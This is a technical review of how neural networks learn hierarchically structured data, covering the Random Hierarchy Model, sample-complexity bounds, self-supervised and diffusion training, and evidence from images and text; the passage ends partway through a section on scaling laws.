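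In real photographs, the lowest-level features have some correlation with the label. In the 2020 paper, a linear classifier given a single 3 × 3 patch reached 18% to 21% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 0.25% to 0.46% on ImageNet, where chance is 0.1%. But the theorem requires correlations at every level, and nobody knows the intermediate functions behind a photograph's label. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz used the layers of a trained ResNet as a substitute and found that features at single positions predicted the class better than chance, even in early layers. This is weak evidence about the task itself, because training had selected those features for predicting the class.

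A learner could also use signals other than correlation with the label. In *Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models* (Mossel, 2016), the examples are species at the leaves of an evolutionary tree. Each species has a string of letters, like DNA, and each letter is copied from the parent with probability λ and random otherwise. A label such as "mammal" covers a whole branch, and only some species come with labels. Suppose every node has four children, λ is between 1/4 and 1/2, and the alphabet is large. Mossel proved that no algorithm that reduces the labelled data to counts of single letters or small groups of letters then does much better than guessing. An efficient algorithm that rebuilds the tree from the leaves upwards still labels almost every species correctly, because it also compares the unlabelled species with each other.

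Mossel calls the second kind of algorithm deep because it works recursively, but it isn't a neural network. The paper leaves open whether standard training could do the same.

### A proof for the Random Hierarchy Model

Ren and colleagues prove that a convolutional network can learn the Random Hierarchy Model from labels alone if it has one layer per level of the grammar and is trained from the bottom up.

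The first stage trains the bottom layer to predict the class from only the first patch of each string, using least squares with a small penalty on the weights. In the example grammar, the pairs 52 and 63 are synonyms for the hidden symbol b. The best prediction for 52 is the list of the eight class frequencies among strings that start with 52. Synonyms have the same true frequencies, so this list can represent b.

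Training then freezes this layer and applies it to every patch. Because of sampling error, the lists for 52 and 63 are close but not equal. The next layer therefore begins with many random sine and cosine functions, which map nearly equal lists to nearly equal outputs and clearly different lists to almost perpendicular outputs. The second layer effectively receives discrete symbols again, and it learns in the same way from fresh examples. Repeating this process L times gives the class.

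The bottom level needs the most examples, on the order of m^L, as in Cagnetta and colleagues' counting argument. Errors do not build up from level to level, because the accuracy required at one stage depends only logarithmically on the accuracy required at the next.

The resulting bound is m^((1+o(1))L) examples, where the o(1) term vanishes as the problem grows but matters a lot for small problems. The full formula multiplies m^L by v²m²sL, as well as constants and logarithms. In the six-level grammar with v = 8, the factor v²m²sL is about 12,000, which gives 50 million examples before constants and logarithms. The law that Cagnetta and colleagues measured gives 32,768. The theorem therefore confirms how the number of examples grows, but it can't be used to estimate the number itself.

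Ren and colleagues trace the proof to three conditions, which they state informally and expect to apply to other tasks:

- The label must correlate with the lower-level parts. Parity violates this condition.
- The signal from the label must be clean, meaning that a layer fitted to the label does not absorb structure that belongs to higher levels. In the grammar, the choice between 52 and 63 is independent of the label once b is fixed, so the bottom layer can learn nothing about the label beyond what b reveals.
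- The features must be identifiable, at least roughly. Fitting the label has to leave the layer with outputs that later layers can use, which here means that pairs with different parents must have different lists.

The three conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. In the proof for the grammar, they become precise requirements on the rules. Ren and colleagues show that random rules meet these requirements with high probability if each symbol is equally likely to come first in a patch and v, m and s all grow in proportion to log d.

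The theorem also assumes that the designer knows s, that the network's patches coincide with the branches of the tree, and that the layers train one at a time. Each stage is then a convex problem, so gradient descent can't get stuck, and a formula would give the same answer. Training this way avoids the interactions between layers that make ordinary deep training hard to analyse. The theorem doesn't cover training all layers together, as Cagnetta and colleagues did in their experiments, or fully connected networks, which found the patches by themselves in those experiments.

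### The cost of having too few layers

Ren and colleagues' theorem does not prove the conjecture that shallow networks need on the order of m^(s^L) examples. For the six-level grammar, that would be 4^64, or about 3 × 10^38.

In 2019, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz did prove results for both deep and shallow networks, but for a different hierarchy. Their function is an AND of ORs of ANDs. Any network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and bounded weights needs at least 2^(c(d/2)^(1/3)) units to compute it, for some constant c. Layer-by-layer gradient descent learns the same function in polynomial time from data generated from the top down. As far as they knew, this was the first family of tasks with both properties.

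The cube root makes the lower bound weak for inputs of ordinary size. For an input of size 2,000, the exponent is only 10c. The bound also applies only to networks that get every possible input right by a fixed margin, so a small shallow network might still be right on most inputs.

Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, study a target built in two stages from d normally distributed inputs. The first stage computes d^ε hidden features, each a quadratic function of all the inputs, and the second combines them in another quadratic function. The result is a polynomial of degree 4, and a kernel method needs about d^4 examples to learn it whether or not it has this structure. A method that finds the hidden features first should need only about d^(2+ε). For d = 100 and ε = 1/2, that is 100,000 examples instead of 100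 million. The smaller number is close to the number of unknowns, since there are ten features with about 5,000 coefficients each.

The method computes the roughly 5,000 products of pairs of inputs for each example, measures how each pair of these products varies together with the label, and arranges the results in a matrix. A few eigenvalues should stand out, and their eigenvectors give the hidden features. Repeating the procedure on those features gives the second stage, and neither stage uses gradient descent. In simulations with d between 80 and 140 and ε = 1/2, the error fell at around d^2.5 examples, as predicted.

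The proof is incomplete because it is still a conjecture that the leading eigenvectors recover the true features. Tabanelli and colleagues prove bounds for ε below 1/3 on the matrix's components along the true feature directions, and on the second stage when the true features are given. Since every hidden feature depends on all the inputs, the example supports learning in stages but does not test whether locality helps.

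### When the layers have to train together

Training one layer at a time has a weakness, which is that later layers cannot repair an early mistake. A small example shows how such a mistake arises. Let x1 and x2 be independent standard normal inputs, and let the target be

f = x1x2 + 0.1 (x1x2)².

The natural solution has two stages, first u = x1x2 and then u + 0.1u². Suppose the first layer can represent any quadratic function and trains alone to predict f. Its best fit is not x1x2 but

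x1x2 + 0.1 (x1² + x2² − 1),

because the squared term in f correlates with x1² and x2². If this output is all the second layer receives, no second layer can recover f exactly. This violates the clean-signal condition, as the first layer has absorbed part of what belongs to the second.

If both layers train together, the second can take over the squared term, and keeping the extra terms in the first then no longer helps. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li call this backward feature correction. For deep compositions of quadratic functions, they gave a case where layerwise training fails. Ren and colleagues credit them with showing that residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, can learn such functions even when the number of layers grows with the size of the problem. But the proof needs a highly specialised training algorithm, so it does not establish that ordinary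 joint training makes these corrections reliably. Ren and colleagues suggest combining the mechanism with their own layer-by-layer argument in future work.

### Labels for intermediate concepts

If the training data also contain labels for the parts, the parts no longer need to correlate with the final answer. Daniely considers examples that each have N yes-or-no labels, arranged in an unknown hierarchy. The simplest labels are polynomial thresholds of the input, meaning that the sign of a polynomial of some fixed degree K determines the label. Every other label is a polynomial threshold of simpler labels. In images, "curved line" might be a simple label and "leaf" a higher-level one.

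Daniely proves that a residual network trained one layer at a time learns all N labels from a polynomial number of examples, without being given the hierarchy. The first layer gets the simplest labels right because they are polynomial thresholds of the input, which a linear classifier on random features can learn. The next level's labels are simple functions of the exact values of these labels, −1 or 1, but the first layer's outputs only have the right signs. Further layers push the outputs towards −1 and 1 until they are close enough for the network to learn the next level, and the process repeats.

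The hierarchy can have polynomially many levels. For any polynomial-size circuit, even one that deep, there is a set of labels with which the network learns to compute it. According to Daniely, earlier guarantees of this kind covered only functions that a network of logarithmic depth can compute.

With a million examples, however, the theorem requires more than 500 layers per level of the hierarchy, even in the most favourable case. The number of examples required grows as N^(2K+1), where N is the number of labels, so for K = 2 it grows as the fifth power of N.

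Daniely also models the person who supplies these labels, treating this teacher's brain as a circuit with several levels of d neurons, where each neuron depends on K neurons in the level before. The teacher cannot report what single neurons do but can answer many questions about an image, such as whether it contains wheels, windows or dark areas. In the model, each answer is a majority vote among a few randomly chosen neurons on one level, some with their signs flipped.

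If each vote involves three neurons, it agrees with any one of them, after accounting for sign, three times out of four on average. Averaging over all the votes that include a given neuron therefore reveals that neuron's value. Since each neuron on the next level depends on only K such values, the votes on that level are polynomial thresholds of the votes below. The labels therefore form the kind of hierarchy the theorem requires, and the network can learn them level by level.

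This works even if the circuit computes a cryptographic function, which no feasible method could learn from the final outputs alone. Cryptographic security depends on keeping the intermediate values secret, but here the votes reveal them, so each level is a simple function of values the learner already knows.

The number of votes has to be large. For 100 neurons per level, votes of three and no restriction on the inputs, the formula gives tens of thousands of labels per level, ignoring constants. Every example must also have all of these labels. Daniely acknowledges that real training sets usually give only one correct label per example, so a picture labelled "dog" isn't also labelled "animal". Assuming that human labels randomly sample every level of the brain's processing is a further leap, because people can report very little about the earliest levels.

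### Intermediate steps, easier examples and rewards

A language model can get similar help from text if its training data include the steps between question and answer. For parity, suppose each example lists the running products of the five relevant inputs: the first input, then the product of the first two, and so on up to the label. Each entry is the previous one multiplied by one of 128 inputs, so the learner tests 128 candidates at each of five steps, or 640 in total, instead of searching 265 million combinations. A wrong candidate fits a given example only half the time, so with 20 examples the chance that any wrong candidate at any step fits all of them is below one in a thousand. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in 2024 that transformers can learn parity efficiently with this kind of supervision.

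Written steps can also compensate for a short context window, which is a separate problem from the difficulty of the search. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) studies artificial texts that a tree generates from the top down. In one version, the symbols are colours and every node must differ in colour from its parent. A model that writes the bottom row from left to right, and can look back over only a small part of it, loses information about the upper levels. The paper proves that such a model needs a window proportional to the length of the whole text to get simple global properties right. If the model can also write down hidden symbols, it needs a working memory proportional only to log d, because the path from the top of the tree to the current position has only that many nodes. Experiments with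 transformers on texts of 4,096 symbols in three colours matched these predictions. With short windows, the transformers mostly produced texts that no valid colouring of the tree could generate, but they produced valid texts when they wrote intermediate symbols.

Training on a mix of easy and hard examples can replace written steps. Zixuan Wang, Eshaan Nichani, Alberto Bietti and colleagues studied this in 2025 for transformers that learn to compose permutations (rearrangements of a set of items). Short compositions serve as intermediate labels. A network that can combine two permutations can handle four by combining two of its own results, and then eight, so the required depth grows only logarithmically with the number of permutations.

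Developers of recent language models often have only a program that checks the final answer, with no written steps or graded examples. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) analyse training on this signal alone. Their model already has every skill it needs and must learn which one to use at each step. Whether training reinforces a choice depends on what they call the task-advantage ratio, the probability of a correct final answer when the model makes that choice divided by the probability when it does not. If the correct choices keep a clear advantage, the model learns the whole chain of steps in a number of training rounds that grows with the square of the chain's length. Without that advantage, training can take exponentially long or settle on a wrong chain.

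The ratio depends on the starting model as well as the task. Suppose a model tries to solve the parity problem by multiplying in one of the 128 inputs at each of five steps. If it picks at random, a correct pick at one step helps only when the other four are also correct; otherwise the answer is right half the time. The ratio then exceeds 1 by only about one part in ten million, so the reward gives almost no guidance. If the model already picks correctly half the time at every step, the ratio is 1.06, a difference that a few thousand attempts would be enough to detect. Barzilai and colleagues prove that a poor starting model can make training on final answers fail even for very simple compositions.

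## Learning the hierarchy without labels

Most text and images come without labels, let alone labels for intermediate concepts. Language models and image generators learn by predicting one part of the data from the rest. In next-token prediction, the network predicts the next symbol of a text. In masking, it fills in hidden symbols, and in denoising, it restores symbols that were replaced at random.

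We can also use the Random Hierarchy Model to calculate how many examples these tasks require, by taking its strings without their class labels. The distance between two parts of the tree again determines this number, but the learner now finds the lowest latents first.

### Counting the rules on a path

In the example grammar, green expanded to CF, C to bh and F to ab, and these four symbols expanded to 52, 77, 14 and 63. Suppose the learner has to predict the last symbol of the string 52771463 from the other seven. The 6 next to it is the strongest clue, and the pair 14 is the second strongest. The other three expansions of a have the same correlation with the last symbol as 14 does. A learner can therefore identify all four as synonyms by counting how often each pair occurs with each possible last symbol, just as it could by counting how often each pair occurs with each class.

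Three rules lie on the path between 14 and the last symbol: a → 14, F → ab and b → 63. Each is one of m alternatives, and the symbol at the top of the path is one of v, so there are v·m³ routes. They lead to v²m outcomes, since there are vm allowed pairs and v possible last symbols, which makes m²/v routes per outcome on average. As with labelled data, the random rules shift the frequency of an outcome by a relative amount of about (m²/v)^(−1/2). The relative sampling error is (P/(v²m))^(−1/2). The two are equal at

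P = v·m³,

which is 512 for v = 8 and m = 4.

Each further unlearned rule on the path multiplies this number by m. Once the network can replace pairs with their parents, the first half of the string becomes bh. To group bh with the other expansions of C, the network again uses correlations with the last symbol, but now the path has four rules: C → bh, green → CF, F → ab and b → 63. This takes v·m⁴ examples. Korchinski and colleagues estimate that learning the latents at level ℓ takes about v·m^(ℓ+2) examples. The highest latents below the class are at level L − 1, so the whole hierarchy takes about v·m^(L+1). For s = 2, v = 8 and m = 4, this equals 32d², which is polynomial in the number of inputs d.

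Without class labels, the bottom level is the easiest to learn, rather than the hardest as it was with labels, because the bottom pairs have a nearby target. Each level is harder than the one below, so performance should improve in stages.

Latents also simplify the prediction. To predict the final 3, a learner that knows the grammar needs only the 6, the a and the C, which summarise everything relevant in the other seven symbols. With six levels, six symbols summarise the other 63. A learner that counted whole strings would need a number of examples exponential in their length.

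### Next-token prediction in steps

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, trained transformers with three attention layers to predict the last symbol of strings from a three-level grammar with s = 2, v = 32 and m = 8. The test loss fell in steps, and we can read each step as shortening the list of candidates for the last symbol. By their formula, knowing only the neighbouring symbol leaves about 9 of the 32 symbols possible on average, knowing the previous three leaves about 3, and knowing all seven leaves fewer than 2. The theory predicted these steps at about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million examples, in good qualitative agreement with the measured curves.

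A second experiment limited how many preceding symbols the transformer received. With three symbols, for instance, the loss followed the first two steps and then leveled off, as predicted. The later improvement therefore came from using more distant parts of the string.

They also swapped synonyms in the inputs of convolutional networks trained on a four-level grammar and compared the effect with that of changing the latent itself. As the training set grew, layers stopped responding to swapped synonyms but still responded to a changed latent. This happened at about the same training set sizes as the steps in the loss, and higher latents required more data.

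These steps are farther apart than the law v·m^(ℓ+2) implies. Cagnetta and Wyart had assumed that the network must learn the synonyms at each position from that position's correlation with the last symbol. The path from 52 to the final 3 has five rules, so under this assumption learning synonyms in the first half of the string takes v·m⁵ examples, and level ℓ takes v·m^(2ℓ+1). But the same rules apply at every position, so a learner could find the synonyms of 14 from v·m³ examples and then use them in the first half too. That would leave only four unlearned rules on the path to the next level.

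Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, found that convolutional networks take this shortcut and transformers do not. On four-level grammars, each architecture's loss fell towards its minimum at the rate predicted by the law for that architecture. For v = 16 and m = 4, the excess loss should fall as 1/P for the convolutional network, so halving it takes twice as many examples, and as 1/√P for the transformer, so halving it takes four times as many. Changing the optimiser shifted the transformer's curve but did not change its slope.

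Networks with local connections but no weight sharing followed the convolutional curve for the first two steps, then had the same slope as the transformer. Weight sharing therefore changes how the number of examples grows with depth here, unlike in the one-step argument for labelled data. With labels, every bottom pair is equally far from the class, so no position is easier to learn from than the others. When the target is a symbol in the string, the pairs near it are easier, and weight sharing applies what the network learns there to the rest. Transformers also reuse their weights across positions but have to learn from data how the positions relate, and they gained no such benefit in these tests.

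### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to restore corrupted examples, then generates new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) tested such models on strings from the grammar, which they corrupted by replacing symbols at random. Their network was a convolutional U-Net whose first L layers each shorten the string by a factor of s and whose last L layers expand it again, with direct connections between layers of the same length. They trained it on P distinct strings and stopped early to prevent memorisation.

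The researchers generated 1,024 strings from each trained network and measured the fraction that obeyed the rules at each level. A string can obey the rules at the bottom level but break them higher up. In the example grammar, every pair of digits might be one of the 32 allowed pairs, while two neighbouring parents form a pair that no symbol expands to.

The networks learned the lowest rules first. They can do this by memorising which groups of symbols are allowed, which takes about v·m examples. The rules at each higher level ℓ depend on the latents at level ℓ − 1, so they should take about v·m^(ℓ+1) examples. The measured accuracies agreed with this dependence on m. In two-level grammars, the number of examples at which half of the generated strings obeyed the top rules grew as m³. With intermediate amounts of data, the networks produced strings that were correct locally but not as a whole.

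Favero and colleagues also ran a simple clustering algorithm that groups synonyms by their correlations with a visible symbol. The number of examples it needed grew with m in the same way as the network's. When the algorithm used correlations with a whole group of visible symbols, that number was closer to the network's. Inside the U-Net, the shortening layers became insensitive to swapped synonyms one level at a time, and the expanding layers regained that sensitivity, which they need to output specific symbols. The generated strings began to obey the rules at level ℓ just when the network became insensitive to synonyms one level below.

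This is good evidence, though not proof, that the diffusion models learned the latents through correlations. The paper derives the link between correlations and gradient descent only for a single training step of a linear model that predicts one symbol from an adjacent group.

### Predicting latents instead of symbols

The higher levels take many examples to learn because the target stays at the bottom of the tree while the groups to be learned move up. Korchinski and colleagues (May 2026) analyse a learner that also moves the target up. After learning the first level, it replaces 52771463 with b h a b and uses the pair bh to predict the last b instead of the original 3. The path from bh to b has three rules, C → bh, green → CF and F → ab, the same number as the path from 14 to 3. This distance between group and target is the same at every level, so learning the whole hierarchy should take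 about v·m³ examples at any depth.

The table compares the laws for the six-level grammar with v = 8 and m = 4, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Latents at level | Predicting symbols, v·m^(ℓ+2) | Predicting the last symbol without the shortcut, v·m^(2ℓ+1) | Predicting latents, v·m³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 512 |
| 3 | 8,192 | 131,072 | 512 |
| 4 | 32,768 | 2.1 million | 512 |
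| 5 | 131,072 | 34 million | 512 |

Learning the whole hierarchy therefore takes 131,072 examples when predicting symbols and 512 when predicting latents. With twelve levels, predicting symbols takes 537 million examples, while predicting latents still takes 512.

### The clustering algorithm

Korchinski and colleagues prove this for an algorithm called iterative latent clustering, which is given s, v and L but not the rules. In the example grammar, it works as follows.

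1. Choose a pair of positions in the string and a target position in the neighbouring pair, so that the two share a grandparent but not a parent.
2. For each of the 32 allowed pairs, count how often each of the eight symbols occurs at the target position. This gives a list of eight frequencies for each pair.
3. Sort the 32 lists into eight clusters of similar lists. With unlimited data there would be only eight different lists, because synonyms have identical ones.
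4. Replace every pair in every string with the number of its cluster, which halves the length of the strings.
5. Repeat the procedure on the shorter strings until only the top-level symbols remain.

The cluster numbers are arbitrary, so the algorithm may call b "5". The next round works as long as the numbering is consistent. The algorithm can use the same P strings in every round.

The proof compares two distances. With P examples, each of the vm allowed groups occurs about P/(vm) times at a given position, so sampling moves its list by about √(vm/P). The true lists of two different parents are about √(1 − ρ)/m apart, where ρ = m/v^(s−1) is the fraction of all possible groups that the grammar allows. These distances are equal at

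P = v·m³/(1 − ρ).

In the example, 32 of the 64 pairs are allowed, so ρ is 1/2 and this equals 1,024. Each allowed pair then occurs about 32 times, and both distances are about 0.18. Reliable clustering requires a sampling error several times smaller than the separation, so the number of samples needed is larger than this estimate by a constant factor.

The theorem has several conditions. The grammar must be balanced, meaning that all allowed groups are about equally common. Otherwise, the rarest group would determine the number of examples needed. The grammar must also be separated, so that no two parents have lists much closer together than √(1 − ρ)/m. Large random grammars should satisfy both conditions, although for separation the paper relies partly on a heuristic argument that the lists point in random directions.

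Learning without labels also requires the fraction ρ to be below 1. If each of the eight symbols had eight expansions instead of four, all 64 pairs would be allowed and every string of digits would be equally likely. The strings would contain no correlations, so no method could learn the rules from the strings alone. The addition grammars that convolutional networks failed to learn also have ρ = 1, so unlabelled data would not have helped.

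Finally, the clustering step has to work whenever every list is within an eighth of the minimum separation from its true position. This requirement is mild because the lists of two synonyms are then at most a quarter of the separation apart, and those of two groups that aren't synonyms are at least three quarters apart. Joining all lists closer than half the separation therefore gives the right clusters. This method requires knowing the separation, though, and the experiments instead used k-means, a standard method that can get stuck in a poor solution.

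Errors do not build up from level to level, because a correct clustering replaces noisy lists with exact symbols. Depth enters the bound only through the factor log(Lvm/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. This factor appears because every group at every level has to be identified correctly. For δ = 0.01, going from six levels to twelve raises the bound by about 7%.

In simulations with five levels, s = 3 and v = 8, the number of examples the algorithm needed to recover half the hierarchy correctly grew as m to the power 3.1 ± 0.3. The law for predicting symbols would give a power of 6.

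### A network trained by gradient descent

The clustering algorithm counts and sorts explicitly, so Korchinski and colleagues also built a neural network of L − 1 stacked modules to do the same job. In each module, a predictor takes a group of symbols and predicts the symbols in the neighbouring groups. A clusterer then turns each prediction into a label, which becomes input to the next module. Training rewards the clusterer for giving similar predictions the same label and dissimilar predictions different ones. The clusterer is not given the number of labels to use, and it has enough available to assign every synonym a different one.

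A network that predicts its own latents could make every prediction correct by making all the latents the same, a failure known as collapse. This network uses the usual remedy, which is to take the targets from a second copy of the network, called the teacher. The teacher's weights follow those of the first copy, the student, with a delay.

With four levels, s = 3 and v = 10, the number of examples this network needed grew as m to the power 2.9 (+0.4/−0.3), compared with a power of 5 for predicting symbols. In another test with m = 8, the number stayed about the same for grammars of three to seven levels, whereas it would grow 4,096-fold under the law for predicting symbols.

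The modules did not need to be trained together. Blocking gradients between them, so that each learned only from its own prediction and clustering errors, did not change the growth with m. Without the delayed teacher, the network collapsed if the clustering error could alter the predictor, because trivial predictions are easy to cluster. Also blocking the gradient from the clustering error to the predictor prevented the collapse.

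### Why data2vec behaves the same way

Unlike that network, whose modules match the levels of the grammar, data2vec (Baevski et al., 2022) trains a single transformer, the student, on inputs with some positions masked. The teacher, a delayed copy of the student, receives the complete input. At each masked position, the student predicts the average of the outputs of the teacher's last few layers.

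Korchinski and colleagues trained data2vec on four-level grammars with s = 2 and v = 16, masking 15% of the symbols. They then froze the transformer and trained a small network on its outputs to predict the class. The number of unlabelled strings needed for this to work half the time grew as a power of m, with an exponent of 2.8 (+0.3/−0.4). When they trained the same transformer to predict the masked symbols themselves, the exponent was 5.

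Their explanation treats training as a sequence of phases:

- At the start, the teacher's layers have learned nothing, but they pass along a trace of their input. Predicting their output therefore amounts to predicting the masked symbol. With about v·m³ examples, the student can group the synonyms in nearby pairs, and so it represents the first-level latents.
- The teacher's weights catch up with the student's. Its output at the masked position now also contains the first-level latent above that position, so this latent becomes part of the target.
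- The student predicts this latent from neighbouring pairs of first-level latents, three rules away, which reveals the second level. The teacher catches up again, and the process continues to level L − 1.

The argument also explains why the method does not collapse to constant outputs during these phases. The teacher's output always contains something the student cannot yet predict, so constant outputs would not minimise the error. Once the student has learned the last level, nothing new remains to predict, and collapse becomes possible.

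The argument assumes without proof that the teacher's output contains each learned latent in a simple linear form and that gradient descent picks up any correlation strong enough to detect. Measurements supported the first assumption. They also showed that data2vec maps synonyms at all three levels below the class to similar internal states, and that it starts to do so at training set sizes proportional to v·m³.

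The experiments do not show how many examples data2vec saves for a given grammar. In the comparison with masked symbols, every training step used fresh strings, so the number of examples used also depends on how fast each method trains. Only the growth of that number with m can be compared between the two methods. For data2vec, the growth was the same with a fixed training set.

The masked-symbol transformer also did better than the m⁷ scaling that would follow here from v·m^(2ℓ+1), the law for transformers that predict only the last symbol. A likely reason is that random masking puts a target near every pair at some point in training, so the transformer does not have to learn distant pairs from weak correlations.

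### Stacked designs

Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, also predict latents instead of raw inputs. In 2022 Yann LeCun proposed stacking them into a hierarchical version, H-JEPA, in which higher modules predict more abstract latents. Korchinski and colleagues infer that such stacking is largely redundant, because a single data2vec module already finds every level of the data's hierarchy. This would explain why stacked versions have so far brought moderate improvements at best.

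However, they did not train an H-JEPA on the grammar, and they chose data2vec over a JEPA because data2vec has a published recipe for symbols. The inference is also about discovering latents, and a stack has other uses. *H-JEPA* (October 2026) trains a stacked design for visual planning. Each level predicts its own next latent state from earlier states and actions, and higher levels take longer time steps. Predictions over longer steps could help a planner even if a single module would find the same latents.

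### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Unlabelled data cannot reveal which top-level pairs belong to the same class, however much of it there is. In the example grammar, CF, AA, GB and EH are the four expansions of green. A learner can discover that these are among the 32 allowed pairs of top-level symbols. But all 32 are equally common, and each summarises an entire string, so nothing outside the pair can correlate with it. The strings would look the same if CF belonged to red. Consistent with this, synonyms at this level showed no sign of clustering in data2vec.

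Once the learner knows the latents, about vm labelled examples are enough to fill this gap. In the example, the learner only has to see each of the 32 top-level pairs with its class. After 73 random labelled strings, a new string has a 90% chance of containing a top-level pair that the learner has already seen. Learning the six-level grammar from labels alone takes about 32,768 strings.

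## Tests on real images and text

The Random Hierarchy Model generates data from known rules, so researchers can check whether a network has found the hidden symbols. Tests on real data such as photographs and Wikipedia articles, whose underlying rules are unknown, look for indirect signs of a hierarchy. Other kinds of structure can produce some of the same signs.

### Four networks on CIFAR-10

In 2017, Poggio and colleagues trained four networks on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Two were convolutional, one with weight sharing and one with separate filters at each position. Both had four layers of 3 × 3 patches followed by a fully connected classifier. The other two were fully connected, one with two layers and one with five, and had 512 units in each hidden layer. All four were trained for 60 passes through the data, with random shifts and mirror images added.

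The two convolutional networks did about equally well, and both clearly outperformed the fully connected ones. The number of weights doesn't explain the difference. Going by the layer sizes, the network with shared filters had about 100,000 weights, and the one with separate filters had between half a million and a million, depending on how it treated the edges of the image. The fully connected networks had about 1.6 and 2.4 million. The network with separate filters was closer in size to the fully connected networks but performed like the one with shared filters.

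This supports the claim that locality matters more than weight sharing, but the random shifts probably helped the network with separate filters. An eye in one corner of a photograph appears a few pixels away in a shifted copy, so neighbouring filters learn from similar patterns. The training data then provide part of what weight sharing would have built in.

The experiment also lacks a shallow local network, so it can't show that local networks need to be deep. A model that sums local terms might have done nearly as well, although Bietti's kernels gained about seven points on the same photographs from interactions between patches.

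### An estimate from the grammar

The law for labelled data, P* ≈ n_c m^L, also gives an estimate of how many training images CIFAR-10 requires. Cagnetta and colleagues set n_c = 10 and L = 3 and vary m from 5 to 15, which gives 1,250 to 33,750 images. They call this range comparable to what modern architectures need, based on a ResNet they trained on subsets of the data.

However, the values of m and L were chosen as reasonable, not measured, and the estimate is very sensitive to both. With two levels, the same values of m give 250 to 2,250 images, and with four levels they give 6,250 to 506,250, although the whole training set has only 50,000. Almost any result would have been compatible with some plausible choice. The estimate shows that the law can give a realistic number for photographs, but it barely tests the law. A proper test would require measuring how many interchangeable versions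 the parts of a photograph have, without using the number of images a network needs.

### Changing the class but keeping the details

The theory also makes a more specific prediction about diffusion models. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) add noise to an example for t of the T steps that would turn it into pure noise, then use the model to remove the noise. The result is nearly the original example when t is small and an unrelated one when t = T. The prediction is about intermediate values of t.

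For the Random Hierarchy Model, the best possible denoiser is a procedure called belief propagation, which passes probabilities up the tree from the noisy inputs and back down again. Suppose it gives the correct symbol a probability of p at one level. Averaged over random rules, and using only information from below, the probability at the next level up is about

p′ = [p^s + cρ(1 − p^s)] / [p^s + ρ(1 − p^s)],

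where ρ is again the fraction of groups that the grammar allows, and c = (m − 1)/(mv − 1) is a small number.

For s = 2, v = 32 and m = 8, the grammar allows a quarter of all pairs. If p is 0.35 at the bottom, it rises to 0.97 after ten levels, but if it starts at 0.25, it falls to 0.03, which is no better than guessing among 32 classes. Above a threshold of about 0.29, errors can be corrected using neighbouring symbols, because a wrong symbol usually produces a pair that the grammar doesn't allow, while below the threshold errors spread upwards. This threshold exists only if sρ is less than 1. Otherwise, any noise makes the class impossible to recover if the tree is deep enough.

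A small increase in noise can therefore erase the class, while the low-level symbols change gradually. Beyond the threshold, the new example should belong to a different class but still contain some details of the original example.

Sclocchi and colleagues tested this on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class, with a diffusion model trained without class labels. They compared how each layer of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained to classify images, responded to each original and its altered version. Around t = T/2, the similarity dropped sharply in the final layer but declined smoothly in the first layers. Beyond that point, similarity was highest in the first layers. ResNets gave the same pattern. In one example, a leopard became a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. In another, a car became a sofa whose armrests had the shape of the car's headlights.

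A sudden change of class can also occur without a hierarchy. If the photographs of each class formed a separate cloud of points, enough noise would merge the clouds, and the denoised picture could then end up in any of them. Sclocchi and colleagues argue, however, that such models do not reproduce the survival of low-level features after the class has changed. This survival was not an obvious result to expect, because earlier researchers had reported that strong noise preserves only large-scale features.

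However, the measurement is less direct than the calculation because it uses the layers of ConvNeXt as a proxy for the levels of the hierarchy. Training had already made the network's final layer respond very differently to different classes, so part of the sharp drop may come from the classifier. The experiment also doesn't show how many levels separate the details from the class.

### Words and patches that change together

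The same theory predicts which parts of an example change together. When a symbol high in the tree changes, many of the inputs below it change too. Higher symbols begin to change near the class transition, so the blocks of changed inputs should be largest there and smaller with either less or more noise. In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in simulations of a nine-level grammar and then looked for the same peak in text and photographs.

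In the text experiments, researchers hid a fraction of the tokens in 300 passages of 128 tokens from Wikipedia articles and had a diffusion language model fill them in, 50 times for each fraction. When they hid few tokens, isolated words changed. When they hid about 60%, clusters of words changed, and the changes were correlated over 7 to 8 tokens. This distance shrank when they hid more. For images, they used 344 ImageNet photographs with 128 runs each and compared the changes across a 7 × 7 grid of patches. The correlations were strongest when the diffusion time t was between 0.6T and 0.7T, the same range in which the class changed.

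Correlations between neighbours are not enough to produce such a peak. As a control, Sclocchi and colleagues analysed a random field with long-range correlations but no hidden symbols. Its blocks of change kept growing until t = T.

This rules out one simple alternative, but the control is a continuous field, not a model of text. Suppose each phrase of seven or eight tokens had a single hidden cause, with no further levels above it. A moderate amount of noise would sometimes replace that cause and change several words at once, so this flat model might also produce a peak. The evidence for many levels would be a range of block sizes, and eight tokens correspond to only three levels in a binary tree. The position of the peak doesn't help to show many levels either, because the theory can't predict it for text unless the rules are known. The peak was at 0.3T in the simulated grammar and 0.6T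 in text.

### Predicting a scaling law from text

A language model's test loss typically falls as a power of the number of training tokens. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the exponent from two measurable properties of the text.

One property is how much a longer context helps predict the next token. Let H_n be the average uncertainty about the next token given the previous n tokens. As n grows, H_n approaches a lower limit, and the gap between them shrinks as n^(−γ). The other property is how quickly correlations fade with distance. The strongest correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−β).

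In a sample of P tokens, random errors in the measured correlations are about P^(−1/2). Correlations are therefore detectable only up to a distance of about

n* = P^(1/(2β)).

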